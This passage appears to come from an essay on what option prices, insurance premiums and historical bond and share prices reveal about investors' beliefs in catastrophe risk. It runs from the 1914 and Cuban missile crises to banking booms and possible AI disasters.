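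Suppose an index stands at 1,000 and can only end the year at a multiple of 100. A one-year put costs $0.96 with a strike of 600, $3.84 with a strike of 700 and $10.56 with a strike of 800. A trader buys the 600 put and the 800 put and sells two of the 700 puts, for a net cost of $3.84. If the index ends at 700, she collects $100 from the 800 put and owes nothing. If it ends anywhere else, the payoffs on her puts add up to zero. At 600, for example, she collects $200 from the 800 put and pays $100 on each of the two puts she sold.

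She has therefore paid 3.84 cents for each dollar she would receive at 700. If a safe bond that pays $1 in a year costs 96 cents, the risk-neutral probability that the index ends at 700 is 3.84/96, or 4%. Repeating the calculation at every strike gives the whole distribution. With strikes very close together, it becomes

risk-neutral density at K = (1/B) × d²P/dK²,

where P is the price of a put with strike K and B is the price of the safe bond.

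Two option prices are enough to estimate the chance of a crash. Buying an 800 put and selling a 700 put costs $6.72 and pays $100 if the index ends at 700 or lower, which implies a risk-neutral probability of 7%. If investors value a dollar three times as much after such a crash as otherwise, they believe its probability is only about 2.4%.

The main difficulty in using index puts to study AI risk is that they pay the same whether AI, a war or a banking crisis caused the market to fall. Few options run for more than two or three years, and those with very low strikes trade thinly. Option prices can therefore show what investors fear about next year's stock market, but very little about their fears of an AI disaster in 2040.

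### Options that span a political date

Researchers can sometimes link an option's price to one cause by comparing options with different expiry dates. Bryan Kelly, Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this method to study what investors pay for protection against political news. They compared index options whose lives included a national election or a global summit with similar options that expired earlier or later. The options that spanned the event tended to cost more, especially when the economy was weak.

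The amount that a scheduled vote adds to the price of an option is the closest thing to a market price for a policy shock. Suppose a $100 share typically moves by 1.5% a day. Over 20 trading days its typical move is 1.5 × √20, or 6.7%, and an option to sell it at $100 costs about $2.70. Now suppose that parliament will vote within those 20 days on a law that would cut the share's value by 10%, and investors think the law has an even chance of passing. The vote will move the share up or down by about 5%, which raises the price of the option to about $3.40. An option that expires the day before the vote would not include the extra 70 cents.

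There appears to be no study of this kind on AI policy dates. Many important dates would be unsuitable because investors have to know them in advance. Amodei published his September essay without notice, so it could not have raised option prices beforehand. The governor's deadline for SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024, was public. But if the bill would have cost a listed developer 1% of its value and investors gave it even odds of becoming law, the decision would have added less than a cent to the $2.70 option. The midterm elections of November 2026 had a fixed date and clearly mattered to AI companies, but they also mattered for taxes, trade and much else. Comparing chip companies with companies unrelated to AI would help here too.

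### Insurers and AI

Insurance contracts are more specific than options because they name the cause of a loss. In 2025 several large American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from policies sold to companies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. By contrast, Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that pay when a company's AI tool makes costly mistakes.

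Insurers that exclude AI accidents from their policies probably do so because they can't estimate the chance of a claim or fear many claims at once, not because they think accidents are likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, it will pay about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. But if all the companies use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. Its average cost is still $10 million a year, but it now has to keep about $1 billion available.

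Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies against a single accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost each company $1 million. Expected claims are $10,000 per company a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available to pay every claim at once. If investors want an extra 5% a year for supplying that money, the insurer has to collect another $50 million, which raises each company's premium to $60,000. Dividing that premium by the $1 million claim would suggest a 6% chance of an accident, six times the true figure. A high premium or a refusal to insure is therefore weak evidence about the probability of an accident. Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst AI accidents is also about the size of the loss, not its likelihood.

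The new AI insurance policies mostly cover lawsuits and other business losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. Even accurate premiums for these policies would reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe.

### A disaster missing from the data

Someone who buys protection against a crash every year will usually lose money, but that doesn't show that the protection was too expensive. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. Barry Eichengreen summarises the theory in a comment on *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008), a study of how financial markets behaved before and during world wars. Robert Barro, building on work by Thomas Rietz, used data from 35 countries in the twentieth century to estimate that falls in output per person of at least 15% had a probability of 1.7% a year.

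Suppose that in a disaster consumption and dividends both fall by a fraction L, and that this happens with probability p each year. Leaving out the small effect of ordinary ups and downs, the Ramsey rule becomes

safe rate = ρ + γg − p[(1 − L)^(−γ) − 1],

and shares must return more than safe bonds by

risk premium = pL[(1 − L)^(−γ) − 1].

Here γ is relative risk aversion and g is growth in normal years. (1 − L)^(−γ) is the value of an extra dollar after the disaster compared with before, which is about 7.7 if γ is 4 and L is 40%. With ρ at 3%, g at 2% and p at 1.7%, disaster risk lowers the safe rate from 11% to slightly below zero, and the risk premium is about 4.6 percentage points. A small chance of collapse can therefore explain both low interest rates and high returns on shares.

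The premium is very sensitive to the size of the collapse, and shrinks to half a percentage point if L is 20% instead of 40%. The theory's success therefore depends on a few of the worst wars and depressions, and investors might have judged their likely severity quite differently from a historian who knows the outcome.

A quiet period can't show whether investors were too worried. A country has a 42% chance of going 50 years without a disaster if the annual risk is 1.7%, and a 78% chance if it is 0.5%. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely would, after 50 quiet years, still give the higher one a 35% chance. In those years shareholders would have earned about 5.2 points more than bondholders, and a historian looking only at that record might conclude that investors had worried about nothing. The evidence therefore has to come from disasters that happened or nearly happened.

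### Bonds before the world wars

A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria on 28 June 1914, and by 4 August Europe's great powers were at war. Ferguson collected the London yields on their government bonds from The Economist.

| Government | 26 June | 10 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.30% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
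| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.65% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Twelve days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, Austria's bond yield was lower than before it. It then rose, but other countries' yields barely moved until the last week of July. The earliest mention of financial danger that Ferguson found in the English-language press was in The Times of London on 22 July. Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July, and London's and New York's closed on 31 July. London's didn't reopen until January 1915.

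Even the price moves in the last week were a poor forecast of which countries would default. If each yield is the yearly interest divided by the price, British bonds lost about 6% that week and Russian bonds less than 3%. Britain kept paying its debts, but the Bolsheviks defaulted on Russia's in February 1918. Investors were probably selling whatever they could sell quickly. Banks were calling in the loans that brokers had used to buy shares, and foreigners were bringing their money home. By the end of the year, Austrian bonds were down 23% and Russian bonds 8.8% in scattered trades outside the closed exchange.

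Investors had some reason for their calm in July 1914. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, reports that political events seemed to affect London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the previous four decades. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war. Ferguson (2008) goes further and argues that the war can't have looked very likely beforehand, since some of the best-informed people in the world failed to see it coming. This is a fair warning against hindsight, but it assumes that London's bankers would have recognised the danger if it had been there.

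Investors were better at anticipating the Second World War because they remembered the first. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds started to slide in 1935. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. The pound weakened against the dollar from February 1938, as investors apparently moved money to New York. Bonds could also have fallen in the 1930s because many governments defaulted or restricted payments abroad, but Ferguson concludes that investors priced in the war at least a year ahead.

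Some investors correctly predicted the Second World War but misjudged how to profit from it. They had learned from 1914 to buy American shares and avoid British ones, but between September 1939 and May 1945 British shares rose 63%, while the Dow Jones index rose 6% in pounds. Investors who correctly predict an AI disaster could find it just as hard to profit.

Stock markets in the countries that Germany conquered in the Second World War fell less than one might expect. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) cites research that found that the main share indexes in France and Poland fell by less than 25% from their peaks, even though both countries all but ceased to exist as independent states.

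### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. US share prices fell 2.63% the next day (Finer, 2021, *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*). *Time* reported the Dow's biggest drop in four months, London's highest gold price of the year, and speculators buying sugar, grain and copper in case of shortages. But US shares had fallen further on some days that May and June, as Burdekin and Siklos point out, and Mexican shares rose on 23 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, and share prices then climbed for months.

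*The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), a post on the economist Lars Christensen's blog Market Monetarist, notes that the S&P 500 was flat over the 13 days of the crisis and suggests that historians may have exaggerated the danger. This comparison is misleading because the danger was receding by the end of the 13 days, so prices that had fallen on 23 October had good reason to recover. The small fall that day is the relevant evidence of how investors judged the danger.

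Investors also didn't know that American strategic bombers were on the highest alert short of war, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had smaller nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Even Kennedy didn't know about those weapons. Prices can't reflect what hardly anybody knows, so calm markets are poor evidence that the danger was small.

Ferguson prefers another explanation, that nobody could calculate what a nuclear war would do to a portfolio or benefit from hedging against it. That week, The Economist described business reactions as "bewildered rather than considered".

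Finer's evidence casts some doubt on this. In a 1963 survey, most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, so many investors probably expected property to keep some value. Investors also seem to have considered where bombs would fall. On 23 October, companies headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas lost 0.73 percentage points more than other companies. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of companies, and it shrank as the crisis eased. Random groups of companies rarely produced a gap that large. Investors who thought nuclear war was beyond calculation would have had no reason to sell shares in a New York company before shares in a small-town one.

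Investors may still have underreacted to the Cuban missile crisis. The 2.63% fall in share prices fits a 5-point rise in the chance of a war that would halve the value of shares, or a 3-point rise in the chance of one that would destroy 90% of it. From surveys and a list of Cold War crises, Finer estimates that people put the chance of a crisis ending in nuclear war at about 9%. Prices already reflected some of that danger before Kennedy spoke, so Finer uses a model that accounts for this and for changes in interest rates. The model fits the market's fall only with a relative risk aversion of 2.0 if war would have halved survivors' consumption, or 1.4 if it would have cut consumption by 90%. Both values are lower than the 3 and 4 that Barro used to explain the returns on shares.

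So either investors reacted too little, or they minded risk less than economists usually assume, or the surveys don't reflect what investors believed. Finer can't tell which. Polls in the 1960s included many people who owned no shares, so the last possibility deserves a lot of weight.

Burdekin and Siklos argue that the crisis shows up more clearly on the market's worst days. When they look only at the lowest 1% of daily returns, higher uncertainty goes with much lower returns in the United States, Canada and Mexico. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their measure of uncertainty must differ from their description of it. They describe it as the kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the largest moves are) of three days of returns, but by the usual definition any three different numbers have a kurtosis of exactly 1.5. A simpler and more useful estimate in the same paper is that US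 returns were about 0.4 percentage points a day lower during the crisis.

### Warnings in plain view

The argument that investors lacked the facts is weaker for Covid. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. On 19 February, when China had reported more than 70,000 cases, the S&P 500 closed at a record high. It began to fall sharply on 24 February, after an outbreak in northern Italy, and by 23 March it was 34% below that high.

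Some investors had been paying attention. The economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that American companies more exposed to trade with China were already lagging before the general fall. Prices reflected the harm to companies that depended on China, but not yet the closure of offices and restaurants in New York. Earlier outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 had caused much less economic damage, and governments outside China had not yet decided on lockdowns, so a small fall in February could have been reasonable, but a record high is harder to justify.

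Banking crises allow a better test because there have been so many. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They found that bank shares were more likely to crash when bank lending had grown rapidly relative to the economy over the previous three years.

If shareholders had seen the danger of a crash, they would have paid less for bank shares and earned a higher average return to make up for the occasional losses. But after the largest booms, those above the 95th percentile, bank shares returned 37.3% less than safe investments over the next three years. This average includes the booms that ended harmlessly, so it doesn't come from looking only at disasters. A greater appetite for risk can't explain it either, since even investors who didn't mind risk would want to earn at least as much as they could from safe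 investments.

The largest booms are rare, and many countries had them at the same time. Baron and Xiong therefore grouped them into 19 historical episodes and still found significant losses. Their results also hold for 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. They conclude that market prices don't reflect the risk of a financial crisis "until it is too late", and that regulators would do better to watch the growth of lending.

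Bank share prices do give a shorter warning of a banking crisis. *Banking Crises Without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020), which covers 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, found that large falls in bank shares tend to come before depositors and other lenders panic. Shareholders often notice the losses once banks have made them, but tend to miss the risk while lending is still growing.

### Facts about single companies

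Markets have done much better at identifying which companies would gain or lose. Alchian identified lithium as the hydrogen bomb's fuel from the share price of one small producer. Burdekin and Siklos cite several similar findings. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies with nuclear plants lost far more than those without. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investors distinguished between airlines by how much cash they had to survive the fall in travel.

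Share prices have reacted to secret government plans. Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu found that shares in companies that stood to gain if American-backed coups succeeded tended to rise after officials secretly approved the plans, including the plan for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the public threat of nuclear war lowered the whole market by less than 3%.

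Traders can bet on inside knowledge about one company more easily than on the risk of a general disaster. A trader who learns that a company supplies lithium can buy its shares, short another metal producer to cancel out general market moves, and expect to profit within months. If the trader is right, the company's results will confirm it. In July 1914, nobody had comparable knowledge of whether Europe would go to war, and a trader who had sold everything in an earlier crisis would have lost money. A general disaster also moves all shares at once, so there is no unaffected company to hedge with.

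The economists Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring coined the term "disaster myopia" for lenders' tendency to underestimate the risk of a disaster more as the last one recedes into the past. Eichengreen explains that competition can spread the error, because a cautious bank loses business to the others. Ferguson suspects that a world war stops affecting investors after about 25 years, roughly the length of a senior banker's career. On that view, an unprecedented disaster is the hardest kind to price, because no investor remembers one.

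AI could harm particular companies or endanger everyone. In January 2025, investors quickly worked out which companies a cheaper Chinese model would hurt, and in September 2026 cybersecurity shares jumped when Amodei warned of rogue agents. Neither reaction shows that investors would recognise a danger to everyone in time.

### When late prices are reasonable

Even when a market prices the risk of a rare disaster correctly, most of the fall comes only when the disaster happens. Suppose that one diplomatic crisis in 20 leads to a war that halves the value of shares. When a crisis begins, a share worth $100 should fall to $97.50, and that price is correct however the crisis ends. In 19 cases out of 20 the share will recover, and the investors who sold will seem to have overreacted. In the other case it will fall to $50 when war breaks out, and historians will write that the market failed to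 see the risk.

The dip and recovery in October 1962 fit this pattern. The calm of early July 1914 partly fits it, since the decisions that turned a Balkan dispute into a general war came at the end of the month. One crisis can't show whether investors had the odds right. The lending booms are stronger evidence that investors were wrong, because Baron and Xiong could average over many of them and because anyone could have looked up how fast banks were lending.

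The historical record is also biased towards disasters that happened, because few people study cases where experts predicted a disaster, investors ignored the warning and nothing happened. For example, Ferguson worried in his 2008 paper that markets were neglecting the risk of nuclear terrorism. He cited the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of a 20% annual chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, and Matthew Bunn's estimate of a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years.

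No such attack has happened in the 18 years since. If Garwin's figure had been right, the chance of going that long without one would have been only about 2%, so investors who ignored his figure were almost certainly closer to the truth. At Bunn's rate the chance would have been 54%, so the lack of an attack is almost no evidence about whether he or investors were right.
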